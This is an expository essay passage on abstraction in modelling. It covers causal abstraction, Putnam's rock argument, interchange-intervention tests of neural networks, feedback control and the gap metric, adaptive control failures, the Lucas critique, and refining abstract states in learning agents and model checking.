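Researchers often have only the coarse variable, or need it because the fine data are too complicated to use. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) ask what researchers can still conclude in these cases. Most definitions of causal abstraction require the coarse variable to keep values with different effects separate. Xia and Bareinboim call this the *abstract invariance condition*, and point out that it is hard to check and that summaries made by compressing data often don't meet it.

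In an example from insurance, two companies each sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. Claims succeed 90% of the time under one cheap plan and 10% of the time under the other. An analyst records only whether a plan is cheap or expensive, then asks how buying a cheap plan affects the chance of a successful claim.

| Company | Share of its cheap plans that are good | Chance that a claim on a cheap plan succeeds |
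|---|---|---|
| More reputable | 80% | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% |
| Less reputable | 20% | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26% |

Xia and Bareinboim separate the plan's price category, which the analyst keeps, from the exact plan, which the summary leaves out. They treat the exact plan as random, with probabilities set by what each company's customers normally buy. "Buy a cheap plan" then means drawing at random from the company's usual mix of cheap plans, so the question has a definite answer for each company.

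The coarse model also needs a causal link that the fine model lacks. In the fine model, the company affects a claim only through the plan it sells, so the company is irrelevant once the exact plan is known. It still matters if we know only that the plan is cheap, because the company's name helps indicate which cheap plan it is. A coarse model without a direct link from company to claim would wrongly give both companies' cheap plans the same success rate. Xia and Bareinboim prove which links an analyst must add in general, and show that standard methods of causal inference can then determine which coarse questions the data can answer.

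This makes the question definite, but it doesn't recover the lost information. The 74% is an average over two plans, neither of which succeeds 74% of the time, and it would rise to 90% if the company withdrew the bad plan. In the imagined town, where the usual mix is nine units of LDL to one of HDL, the method would give +17 as the effect of 10 more units of total cholesterol. That figure would still badly mislead someone starting a diet that raises only HDL.

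### Matching whole models and matching their parts

By 2026 there were many definitions of causal abstraction and no agreement about when to use each. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, show that many of these definitions are versions of one condition. They use category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together, and represent a causal model as a diagram in which boxes are mechanisms and the wires joining them carry the values of variables.

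Lorenz and Tull distinguish two directions of translation between a coarse model and a fine one. A *downward* abstraction starts with a general question about the coarse model, such as how setting total cholesterol to a given value affects risk, and translates it into a question about setting both LDL and HDL in the fine model. An *upward* abstraction starts with a specific action in the fine model, such as setting LDL to 130 and HDL to 50, and finds the corresponding coarse action, which is setting total cholesterol to 180. Most earlier definitions work upwards, but Lorenz and Tull argue that the downward direction is often more fundamental because it depends on how the models are built and not on particular values.

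Lorenz and Tull also propose a stricter test. The usual test compares the results of interventions on the whole model. Their *mechanism-level* abstraction also requires each mechanism in the coarse model to match a particular arrangement of mechanisms in the fine one. In a coarse model of a bicycle, for example, the pedals might turn the back wheel and the back wheel might move the bicycle. This model passes only if the link from pedals to wheel corresponds to definite parts, such as the chain and sprockets, that do that job when considered on their own. This is closer to what an engineer would want from an explanation, because it indicates which part to inspect when the wheel stops turning. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often real abstractions pass.

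### Putnam's rock

If an abstraction merges too much detail, causes can't be definitely determined from it. An abstraction can also fail if the map between the detailed system and the coarse model is too flexible, because the model can then fit a system unrelated to it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, carries out every simple computation that takes no input. Suppose the computation alternates between states A and B for four minutes, A-B-A-B. The rock's exact physical state is always changing, partly because of influences from outside, so it is in a different state each minute. Call these states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, and define

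A = "p₁ or p₃", B = "p₂ or p₄".

By this definition, the rock goes through A-B-A-B. The laws of physics take it from p₁ to p₂ and from p₃ to p₄, so being in state A even causes the rock to enter state B. Under other definitions, the rock runs a different program in the same four minutes. Putnam was arguing against functionalism, the view that having a mind means having the right functional organisation, such as running the right program. He argued that if every rock runs every program, running a program can't be what distinguishes minds from rocks.

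Beckers and Halpern found a similar problem in the definition of an exact transformation. Suppose two models each have only one possible set of outside conditions, and the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. However different the models are, each is an exact transformation of the other, because τ can send every state of one model to the single state that occurs in the other. Beckers and Halpern block this by requiring the match to hold for every probability distribution over the outside conditions, so nobody can hide a mismatch by giving it a probability of zero. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) avoids the problem with a consistency condition that doesn't depend on the choice of probabilities.

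David Chalmers gave a similar reply to Putnam in a 1996 paper. He argued that a system runs a program only if it goes through the right states and would also have gone on to the right next state had it been in a different one. Putnam's map covers only the four states that the rock entered, so it doesn't match anything in the rock to the rest of the program.

Chalmers conceded that a rock with a clock and a dial attached could still meet the condition for simple programs without input, because the dial setting can stand for the starting state and the clock for the number of steps since. He therefore also required the program's state to have several parts, each located in its own part of the physical system. This requirement is much like constructive abstraction, where no fine variable can contribute to two coarse ones.

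### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

Researchers trying to work out what algorithm a neural network uses seem to be in a better position than Putnam, because they can put the network into states it wouldn't otherwise have entered and see what happens. One task they use gives the network four items and asks whether "do the first two match?" and "do the last two match?" have the same answer. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. If the network works like this, some part of its internal state should record whether the first pair matches.

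To test this, researchers run the network on one input where the first pair matches and on another where it doesn't. They copy the relevant part of the internal state from one run into the other and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions over many swaps is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The information may be spread over many artificial neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible map to all the numbers in a layer of the network, make the swap in the new coordinates, and convert back. They usually allow only linear maps, such as rotations, and use training to find the one that gives the highest accuracy.

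In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that performs the task, under a few assumptions. The most important are that different inputs always leave the network in different internal states, and that every possible output can be produced from every layer. Roughly, the internal state then identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can take account of what the algorithm would do and put the network into a state that gives the matching output. The map produces the fit, much as Putnam's definitions of A and B did.

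A proof that such a map exists doesn't imply that anyone could find it, so the researchers also tried to learn one. With linear maps, the matching-pairs algorithm fitted the early layers of a small trained network but not the third, which might suggest that the network had finished checking the pairs by then. With flexible maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, and it reached over 80% accuracy even on untrained networks.

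They then tested language models from the Pythia family on sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a coin, and Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the answer. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. Yet with a flexible map, the algorithm fitted untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy.

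This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The researchers measured accuracy on examples they hadn't used to find the map, so the result isn't simple memorisation either. But flexible maps didn't make every algorithm fit in practice. An algorithm that begins by copying the first item stayed at about 50% accuracy on the matching-pairs task, which has only two possible answers. Sutter and colleagues think their map was still too simple for that algorithm.

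### Limiting what the map can do

The experiments give some support for going back to linear maps. In the model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once training was complete, and the fit improved roughly as the model got better at the task. A flexible map with eight layers fitted equally well at every stage, so its success gave no information about what the model had learned. Flexible maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit partway through training.

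A linear map will miss anything the network represents nonlinearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found such representations. Someone who allows only linear maps may therefore wrongly conclude that a network doesn't use an algorithm, but someone who allows any map will never reach that conclusion, even when it is true. The researchers know of no principled way to decide which nonlinear maps to allow.

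Researchers had a similar debate about probes like the ones in the orbit experiments. A complicated probe can learn the answer itself instead of finding it in the network. One proposal was to check how well the same probe learns arbitrary labels, which measures how much it can memorise. The equivalent check here would be to search for a map in an untrained network too, and count only how much better the search does on the trained one.

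Another proposal was to penalize a probe for the length of its description, so that a more complicated probe scores better only if it is accurate enough to make up for the added length. Putnam's rock would score badly because its map needs a separate entry for every minute of the computation, and nobody could write those entries without first working out what the program does at each step.

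## What happens when a controller acts on an incomplete model

The causal models described so far predict the result of a single intervention. A controller such as a thermostat, a pilot or a central bank intervenes repeatedly, and each action depends on the result of the last. This feedback can make up for a poor model, because the controller keeps correcting its mistakes, but it can also mean that a detail that hardly mattered for a single intervention determines whether the controller works.

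### Feedback and transfer functions

*Feedback* means that two systems each affect the other. An old steam engine, for example, spins a pair of metal balls called a governor. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and close the throttle, which slows the engine down again. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. An engine whose throttle stays in one position, whatever its speed, runs in *open loop*.

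According to the control textbook *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008), feedback allows engineers to design controllers from strongly simplified models, but it can also make a system unstable, so that small disturbances grow instead of dying away.

Engineers often describe a system by its *transfer function*, which is the ratio of its output to its input. Suppose a motor's speed y responds to a control signal u like this:

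rate of change of y = −y + 100u.

If the signal stays at 1, the speed climbs towards 100 and closes 63% of the gap in the first second. If we write s for "the rate of change of", the equation becomes (s + 1)y = 100u, so the transfer function y/u is 100/(s + 1).

### Two motors that seem the same

Now suppose the real motor is slightly slower to react, because the signal first passes through two components that each add a lag of 0.025 seconds. The transfer function is then

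100 / ((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²).

If both motors start with a signal of 1, the first reaches a speed of 63.2 after one second and the other reaches 61.3. Their speeds never differ by more than 5, so the lags hardly matter for predicting what the motor does by itself.

The simplest way to close the loop is *unit feedback*, which sets the signal to the difference between the target speed r and the actual speed, so u = r − y. For the first motor, this gives

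rate of change of y = −y + 100(r − y) = −101y + 100r,

and the transfer function from target to speed is 100/(s + 101). The speed settles at 99% of the target within a few hundredths of a second.

For the second motor, the same substitution leads to the *characteristic polynomial*, whose roots determine whether disturbances die away or grow:

0.000625s³ + 0.050625s² + 1.05s + 101.

The *Routh test* determines stability without finding the roots. A cubic with positive coefficients is stable only if the product of its two middle coefficients is greater than the product of its two outer ones. Here the products are about 0.0532 and about 0.0631, so the second motor is unstable. Its speed swings above and below the target seven times a second, and the swings double in size about every half second.

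Feedback corrects the first motor's speed in about a hundredth of a second. In the second motor, the lags add up to a twentieth of a second, so the controller keeps pushing long after it should have stopped. The same thing happens when someone in an unfamiliar shower keeps turning the tap because the water hasn't warmed up yet, and then gets scalded.

A gentler controller, whose signal is only half the difference between target and actual speed, would keep both motors stable, and they would settle at 98% of the target. The lags are therefore control-relevant only when the controller reacts strongly.

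### Two motors that seem completely different

Åström and Murray's other example compares 100/(s + 1) with 100/(s − 1). The minus sign makes the second system's output feed its own growth, like an upright broom that falls faster the further it leans, while the first system is more like a broom hanging from a hook. With a steady input of 1, the first system's output is about 99 after five seconds, and the second's is over 14,000.

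Under unit feedback, the two become

100/(s + 101) and 100/(s + 99).

Under the same controller, a system that tends to return to its resting state settles at 99% of the target, and one that tends to run away from it settles at 101%. They take almost the same time to get there. The controller's correction is a hundred times stronger than either tendency, so it hardly matters which one the system has.

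Two systems can therefore be similar enough for prediction but not for control, or the reverse. An engineer who compared each pair only in open loop would accept the dangerous simplification and reject the harmless one.

### Measuring likeness for control

*Unstable Systems and Feedback* (Zames and El-Sakkary, 1981) introduced the *gap metric*, which measures how alike two systems are for feedback purposes. The metric compares the full sets of input and output signals that the two systems allow. The paper showed that feedback can tolerate an error in an open-loop model exactly when the error is small in this metric.

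Åström and Murray use a later version by Glenn Vinnicombe. A transfer function P gives a number for each frequency, which represents how much the system amplifies a wave of that frequency and how far it delays it. The distance between two systems is the largest value, over all frequencies, of

|P₁ − P₂| / √((1 + |P₁|²)(1 + |P₂|²)).

The top of the fraction is the ordinary difference between the systems. The bottom shrinks that difference wherever the systems amplify strongly, because feedback then brings the output close to the target anyway. This is easiest to see for systems that just multiply their input by a fixed number:

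| Multipliers | Ordinary difference | Output under unit feedback, as a share of the target | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 | 100 | 99.0% and 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 | 33% and 60% | 0.50 |

The distance ranges from 0 to 1, and Vinnicombe recommended keeping it below a third. The motors with and without lags are 0.98 apart, although their open-loop behaviour is almost identical. The two systems that differ only in the sign are 0.02 apart.

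The formula needs one extra condition. Suppose the last two systems had a numerator of 0.01 instead of 100. The formula would again give 0.02, but unit feedback would now be too weak to stabilize the second system. Vinnicombe's definition therefore includes a test for such cases and sets their distance to 1.

*Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees* (Papageorgiou and Lanzon, 2006) shows that the smaller the distance between two systems, the more of a controller's safety margin and performance is guaranteed to carry over from one to the other. But a large distance doesn't mean that every controller fails. The gentle controller above, for example, works on both motors.

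*Linear feedback systems and the graph topology* (Cantoni and Vinnicombe, 2002) proved that the gap metric gives the coarsest notion of closeness under which small changes to a system always have small effects on both stability and performance. If two systems get closer by any other measure that ensures this, they also get closer by the gap metric. In this sense, the gap metric leaves out as many differences between systems as it safely can. All of these results concern linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output.

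### What a cruise controller can leave out

Åström and Murray also show that a controller can work even when its model is incomplete. They designed a cruise controller for a 1,600 kg car in fourth gear at 90 km/h. Their model covers the car's forward motion and the engine's pull, but leaves out combustion and the small delays in the electronics. They then simulated the car reaching a 3-degree slope with masses up to 2,000 kg, in third to fifth gear, and at speeds from 36 to 144 km/h. The car was never more than about 2 km/h off its set speed, and it returned to that speed in about 15 seconds.

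The size of error that the controller can tolerate depends on the frequency. The loop is sure to remain stable if, at every frequency,

relative error in the model < 1 / |T|,

where T is the transfer function from target speed to actual speed. This assumes that whatever the model leaves out is stable by itself. For the cruise controller, T is largest for waves that take about 18 seconds. Even there, the real car's response could differ from the model's by up to 87%. For waves that take just over a second, the difference could be five times the size of the model's own response, because the controller barely reacts to anything so fast.

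According to Åström and Murray, a simple model is often good enough if it is accurate around the frequencies where the loop stops amplifying signals and starts to weaken them. Systems that resonate at many frequencies are an exception, because they can also amplify high-frequency signals.

### Controllers that change their own settings

The cruise controller's settings are fixed, but an *adaptive* controller changes its settings while it runs, so an engineer can use it on a machine whose properties nobody has measured. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive methods would always settle down. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed that these proofs depended on an assumption that no physical machine satisfies.

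In their main example, the designer believes that the machine is 2/(s + 1), when it is really

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra part settles in a fraction of a second and makes no difference to a steady output. The controller sets the machine's input to

k_r × target + k_y × measured output,

and adjusts k_r and k_y to make the output match that of an ideal machine. Each setting changes at a rate of minus the error times the signal it multiplies. If the output is too high while the target is positive, for example, the controller lowers k_r.

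Rohrs and colleagues ran simulations with different targets, some with a disturbance added to the output. Every simulation started from settings that would have kept the system stable if the controller had not changed them.

| Target | Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 2 sin(8t) | None | No instability seen |
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t) | None | Unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin(16.1t) | Unstable |
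| 2 | 0.5 sin(8t) | Settings drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3 | Settings drift, then unstable |

The controller can fail in two ways, one of which depends on the frequency of the input. The rule for adjusting the controller's settings relies on the output rising soon after the input rises. This holds on average in the designer's model, where the output never lags the input by more than a quarter of a cycle. But at 16.1 radians per second (about two and a half cycles per second), the real machine lags by half a cycle. Its output is then lowest when its input is highest, so the controller's corrections make the error worse.

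The other kind of failure can happen at any frequency. A persistent disturbance appears in both the error and the measured output, and the controller multiplies these together, so the product contains the square of the disturbance. Because that square is never negative, the product has a positive average and keeps pushing k_y in one direction.

At first nobody would notice, because when the target is constant, any pair of settings that adds up to a half makes the steady output equal the target. These pairs form a line, and the simulations started very close to it, with k_y at −0.65 and k_r at 1.14. Karl Johan Åström explains in a commentary printed with the paper that a disturbance makes the settings drift along such a line. The output can therefore look fine while k_y becomes more negative and the feedback grows stronger. The designer's model remains stable however strong this feedback gets,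 but by the Routh test, the real machine becomes unstable when k_y falls below about −17.

A smaller disturbance only delays the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size, so halving the disturbance makes the controller last four times as long. Rohrs and colleagues tried constant targets with disturbances of various frequencies, and none of the methods they analysed could stop the drift. They concluded that engineers couldn't rely on these methods as published.

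### Safer ways to adapt

The settings drift because a constant target doesn't contain enough information to determine both of them, so the controller fits them to the disturbance. If the target varies in the right way, only one pair of settings gives the right output. Åström therefore suggests that a controller monitor how informative its signals are. When they aren't informative enough, it can either add small test signals of its own or stop adapting. He sums this up as the rule "don't fit a model to bad data" and notes that several practical systems already did something similar.

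Test signals have to be slow enough for the simplified model to be accurate. The fast wave that made the controller fail was varied enough by the usual standard, but Rohrs and colleagues stress that the controller needs enough variation at low frequencies. They also warn that test signals may protect the controller against only very small disturbances and modelling errors.

Other designs limit the adaptation itself. With a *dead zone*, the controller ignores errors no bigger than the expected disturbances. With *leakage*, it constantly pulls its settings back towards a safe value, which stops the drift but leaves a small error even when there is no disturbance. With *projection*, it keeps the settings within fixed bounds. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a version of projection works despite missing dynamics, provided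 the machine is linear and the controller can measure its full state.

These methods all require the designer to know something about what the model leaves out. To choose a bound for k_y in the example, the designer has to know that the danger starts near −17, which the simplified model doesn't show.

### A relation that holds until the road changes

Economists face a similar problem and usually can't run experiments. The economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated it in 1944 with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. These measurements are enough to drive at any chosen speed, but they don't explain how the car works, and they may be wrong as soon as the road or any part of the engine changes.

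Haavelmo said that a relation like this has little *autonomy*, a term he took from his colleague Ragnar Frisch. By his definition, a relation has more autonomy if it holds in more of the ways the system could reasonably be arranged. The laws of friction hold for every engine on every road, so they have more autonomy than the link between pedal and speed, which holds for one engine on one kind of road. A relation with little autonomy can still hold for decades if nothing it depends on changes.

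Haavelmo also distinguished between a factor's *potential* influence, how much it would matter if it changed, and its *factual* influence, how much it mattered in a particular set of data. If all the test drives were on a flat road, the slope would have a large potential influence on speed but no factual influence. Someone who removed everything from the model that didn't help explain those drives would remove the slope. Haavelmo thought economists often did this. Because their data looked simpler than their theories, they discarded the parts of the theories that would have explained the next upheaval.

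Data can also support a relation that is wrong about every cause in it. Suppose the amount of coffee people buy is

100 − 2 × price + income,

and that for years income has been exactly three times the price. Purchases have then always equalled 100 + price, as if people bought more coffee when it cost more. This formula forecasts perfectly as long as price and income rise together. But if a new tax raises the price by 10 and leaves income alone, purchases fall by 20, while the formula predicts a rise of 10. Haavelmo called a relation of this kind, produced by combining several others, *confluent*. It breaks down if any of the relations behind it changes. He thought no calculation could pick out the autonomous relations from data alone, and called finding them an art that depends on knowing the subject.

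Feedback from the speedometer lets a driver climb a hill without knowing how steep it is, as the cruise controller does. Feedback would not help a government that relied on the coffee formula, because the government would start by changing the tax in the wrong direction and might wait months for figures that revealed the mistake.

### The Lucas critique

The equations for the car and the coffee don't depend on anybody's plans, but people change their behaviour when they learn what a government intends to do. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that this makes the standard way of comparing economic policies unreliable. Economists estimated equations from past data, inserted a new policy and calculated the result, assuming the equations would stay the same. Lucas argued that a change of policy usually alters them, unlike an intervention in causal abstraction, which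 changes one variable and leaves the equations for the others unchanged.

Lucas's best-known example is the *Phillips curve*. In 1958, William Phillips found that British wages had risen faster in years when unemployment was low. Other economists found similar patterns for prices, and many concluded that a government could permanently reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the late 1960s, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps objected that this policy would stop working once people expected the inflation. Lucas built a small four-step model in which the curve fits past data well and the policy still fails.

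1. A baker will bake more if the price of bread rises compared with other prices, but not if all prices rise together.
2. She sees the price of bread immediately and learns about other prices only later. When bread costs more than she expected, she has to guess how much of the rise is peculiar to bread.
3. Her best guess depends on past experience. If the general price level has been as unpredictable as the relative price of bread, she will attribute half of the surprise to each.
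4. When all prices rise unexpectedly, every seller makes the same mistake, and the whole economy produces more.

Adding up all the sellers gives

output − normal output = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation).

β is how strongly sellers respond when they think their own price has risen compared with others, and θ is the share of a surprise that they attribute to their own market:

θ = (variance of relative prices) / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level).

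Suppose that θ is one half, that inflation has averaged 2% for years, and that a seller produces 1% more when she thinks her relative price has risen by 1%.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unusual year | 2% | 4% | 1% higher |
| A new policy of 4%, once people expect it | 4% | 4% | Normal |
| A sudden return to the old policy | 4% | 2% | 1% lower |

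An economist with data from the years of 2% inflation would find a reliable relationship in which two extra percentage points of inflation go with 1% more output. The finding would be correct, but a government that used it to justify raising inflation permanently to 4% would get the higher inflation without the extra output.

The slope of the curve can change too. If the new policy also makes the general price level three times as variable, θ falls from a half to a quarter. Sellers have learned that price rises mostly reflect a rise in the general price level, so the same surprise raises output only half as much.

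In Lucas's model, policy can still affect output when it takes people by surprise. The model also doesn't count against using the econometric models to forecast, and Lucas praised their record. He noted that forecasters kept adjusting their equations to fit recent errors and rarely used data from before 1947. This is a sensible way to forecast the next few months if the equations drift, but it doesn't show what would happen under a different policy. Similarly, MuZero's model predicted well for the agent's usual behaviour but less well for other behaviour.

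A model can predict the direction of an effect correctly and still be far off on its size. Lucas's example is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if companies expected the credit to be permanent, but companies that know it will soon end have a reason to buy now instead of later. For a credit that takes effect about every five years and lasts one year, Lucas calculated an effect 4.5 times as large as the standard estimate. He added that the ratio would probably be somewhat smaller in a more realistic model, in which companies need time to adjust.

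### Do deeper parameters stay the same?

The usual response to Lucas is to build models from *deep parameters*, which describe people's preferences and the available technology. In his model, θ changes with policy, while β is supposed to be deep. Lucas expected it to be fairly stable because it reflects how willing people are to work more now and less later, and how easily producers can store goods.

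But deep parameters can also drift. Better refrigeration changes how long a producer can store food, and Lucas acknowledges in a footnote that new technology shifts some parameters whatever the government does. *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), on the blog Uneasy Money, argues that relationships between individual buyers and sellers also depend on the wider economy. Haavelmo had already written that autonomy is relative, because a deeper set of relations might always explain the current one. How deep a model needs to go depends on which changes its user expects to make.

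Deciding which parameters count as deep also takes judgement. Noahpinion's *The Lucas Critique and hard money* (2012), another blog post, argues that macroeconomists settle this by consensus instead of evidence, which leaves room for political bias.

Economists can test whether a relation shifts when policy changes. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used annual data from Britain for 1857 to 1987 and from the United States for 1892 to 1987. They found large shifts in the wage equations when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two main shifts came when countries abandoned the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates broke down in the late 1960s. Lucas would predict such shifts, though the many other changes in 1914 could also have contributed to the first.

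Evidence from a sharper change in policy is mixed. In October 1979, the US Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker began a determined effort to bring down inflation. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* found little sign of a direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, but a substantial effect on the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. One possible reason is that bond traders revise their expectations within hours, while many wages depend on contracts that last for years. People may also have doubted that the Federal Reserve would persist, and Lucas's argument applies only once they believe it will.

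Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper, and concluded that virtually none contained evidence supporting the critique. They also describe tests of *super exogeneity*, which look for a period when the behaviour of an equation's inputs clearly changed and check whether its coefficients changed too. If interest rates start to follow a new pattern and people's demand for money still responds to them as before, the critique doesn't apply to that equation. They found this for the demand for money in Britain, and report that many other studies reached similar conclusions about other relations.

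A test like this can miss a real shift if the data cover only one or two policy changes, or if the changes were small. It also shows stability only under the changes that took place. A relation that held through moderate changes in interest rates might not hold under a kind of policy that nobody has tried, just as a link between accelerator position and speed that holds on flat roads can fail on a hill.

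## Detecting and restoring missing detail

Economists may have to wait for a change of policy before they discover that an equation leaves something out, but an agent that acts many times can search its own records for signs of missing detail. If it finds them, it can split an abstract state to restore a distinction that the summary dropped, which is called *refinement*.

### When the past helps to predict the next step

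The forager that merges full and stripped bushes has a single state, "bush". If full and stripped bushes are weighted equally, the merged model predicts an average reward of 0.5 for every nibble. At a full bush, the forager actually gets 1 from the first nibble and 0 from each of the next two.

The evidence that "bush" leaves something out is in the order of these rewards, not their average, because a bush that gave 1 or 0 at random would also average 0.5. If "bush" were a complete description, the forager's previous action would make no difference to the reward from its next nibble. To test this, the forager can sort its nibbles into those it took on arrival and those it took straight after another nibble. Every nibble on arrival gave 1, and every nibble straight after another gave 0.

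A random bush would yield 1 and then 0 on a quarter of visits, so one such visit isn't enough evidence. But it would do so on ten visits in a row only about once in a million. After ten such visits, the forager can be confident that its summary leaves out something that lasts from one nibble to the next.

This test misses details that don't last, such as the daily humidity that affected one of the photocopiers. That photocopier's owner would have to record the weather too.

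The test can also find details that an agent doesn't need. In Hutter's example of two states with the same value, earlier history could help predict the next state, but merging the two states did no harm. Similarly, if a bush's leaves changed colour in a regular cycle, a forager that split states whenever history improved its forecasts would create a separate state for each stage of the cycle.

### Splitting a state only when it helps to predict reward

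In 1992, Lonnie Chrisman published a method that splits states to improve an agent's predictions of its observations. An agent using it would keep track of the leaf cycle, but wouldn't learn to distinguish two parking spaces that look the same but carry different fines. Chrisman conjectured that an agent couldn't instead split states by their effect on reward, but *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) showed that it could.

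McCallum's agent can't observe the full state of its world, so it learns a *hidden Markov model*. In such a model, unseen states follow one another with certain probabilities, and each produces observations with certain probabilities. The agent starts with a small model and repeats these steps:

1. Act for a while and estimate which hidden state it was in at each moment.
2. For each state and action, record the discounted reward that followed, and sort these records by how the agent arrived in the state.
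3. Work out the average for each group of records, with a margin of error.
4. If the averages differ by more than the margins of error can explain, split the state according to how the agent arrived.
5. Fit the model's probabilities again.

The forager can arrive at "bush" from the path or from a previous nibble. If it always harvests after nibbling, a nibble leads to a total of 1.09 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. The forager therefore splits "bush" into "not yet nibbled" and "already nibbled". It can then tell a full bush from a stripped one even if it can't see the berries. It never splits a state because of the leaf cycle, which has no effect on the totals. According to McCallum, this way an agent can create only as much memory as its task needs, which may be far less than it would need to model everything it can perceive.

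The method is slow, and it uses only one step of history. Suppose a sign at the start of a long path shows which way to turn at the far end to find berries, and a forager that is still exploring turns at random. It always reaches the fork from the same stretch of path, so sorting its experiences by the previous step doesn't separate them by what the sign showed. Splitting the first stretch of path doesn't help to predict reward either, because a random turn is right half the time whatever the sign showed. The forager would have to split every stretch of the path to benefit, but the method tests one split at a time.

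McCallum (1995), in *Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State*, replaced the hidden Markov model with a tree of recent histories. The agent stores its raw experience and lengthens a history only where statistical tests suggest that the extra length reflects the task rather than noise. McCallum reports that this method learns quickly. A later version, U-Tree, also selects which parts of an observation to use, so a forager could see leaf colour but ignore it. Wierstra and Wiering, in *Utile Distinction Hidden Markov Models*, returned to the hidden Markov model but trained it to predict observations and reward together.

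### Allowing everything that might happen

The forager's statistics can't rule out an event that hasn't happened yet, however much experience it has. Engineers who check a program or a circuit often want to prove that some error can never occur. Their detailed model is the code or the design itself, but it usually has far too many states to examine one by one.

In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot published a general theory, called *abstract interpretation*, of how to draw safe conclusions from a simplified version of a program. One of their examples is the rule of signs, which gives only correct answers, though it can't always give one. We can tell that −1515 × 17 is negative without considering the sizes of the numbers, because a negative times a positive is always negative. For −1515 + 17, the signs aren't enough, since a negative plus a positive can be either.

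Engineers can simplify a system's states in the same way. The merged models in earlier sections averaged over the states in each group. An *over-approximation* instead includes a step from group A to group B if even one state in A can lead to a state in B. The abstract model then allows every sequence of events that the detailed model allows, along with others that can't really happen.

If no sequence in the abstract model leads to an error, none in the detailed model does either. If a sequence in the abstract model does lead to an error, the error may be real or a false alarm. This is true of any grouping, because a badly chosen one only produces more false alarms.

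The guarantee covers claims that something never happens, but not claims that something can happen. For instance, nibbling a merged bush can always yield 1, but nibbling a stripped bush never does.

### Using a false alarm to choose the split

A false alarm can also show which distinction the model is missing. Edmund Clarke, Orna Grumberg and colleagues used this idea in *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, which they described in full in 2003. The forager's problem is small enough that we can apply the method by hand.

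Suppose an engineer wants to prove that nibbling never yields 1 twice in a row. In the over-approximation, a nibble in the single state "bush" can yield either 1 or 0, and it always leads back to "bush". A checking program searches for a counterexample and finds one in which two consecutive nibbles each yield 1.

The program replays this sequence in the detailed model and tracks every state the bush could be in. For the first nibble to yield 1, the bush must be full, with either green or red leaves. That nibble leaves the bush stripped, and nibbling a stripped bush never yields 1. The sequence is impossible, so the alarm was false.

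The replay stopped at the stripped states, but the next step was possible only from the full states. The abstract model allowed the sequence because it had merged the two, so the program splits "bush" into "full" and "stripped". It doesn't need to separate green from red. When it checks the claim again, every nibble that yields 1 leads to "stripped", where a nibble yields 0. No sequence of any length now breaks the claim, so the program has proved it for the detailed model too.

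With the hardy bush, which has a one-in-ten chance of staying full after a nibble, the replay would have succeeded and the engineer would have learned that the claim was false. Even an unlikely sequence would disprove the claim, because the claim was that it never happens.

Clarke and colleagues tested their program on designs that included a Fujitsu chip with about 500 latches, each of which stores one bit. The latches have more than 10¹⁵⁰ possible combinations of values, too many to check one at a time. Replaying one sequence takes much less work than examining the whole design, but the program may need many rounds, each with a new search of the abstract model. In the worst case, it keeps splitting until it has restored every detail. Finding the smallest split that removes a false alarm is NP-hard, so the program uses a faster method that may split more than necessary.

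The proof also holds only for the detailed model. If real bushes sometimes regrow their berries overnight and the model doesn't include this, the program will still prove the claim, but the claim will be wrong about real bushes. A forager learning from scratch has no detailed model to replay anything in.

### When to stop practising and refine

A learning agent also has to decide when to refine. If it splits states too early, it has to learn about many states at once. If it waits too long, it keeps practising a distorted version of its problem. Rosas bases a rule on the following limit:

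largest error in value ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ).

The *learning error* is the largest change that another round of updates would make to the agent's value estimates in the simplified problem. The *abstraction error* measures how different the merged states are, using a version of the bisimulation metric that compares each action with its closest match.

Practice reduces only the learning error. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the abstraction error is 0.1. The limit is 6 when the learning error is 0.5, and 2 when the learning error has fallen to 0.1. Once the two errors are equal, further practice can at best halve the limit, in this case to 1. The agent should therefore refine the abstraction as soon as the learning error falls below the abstraction error.

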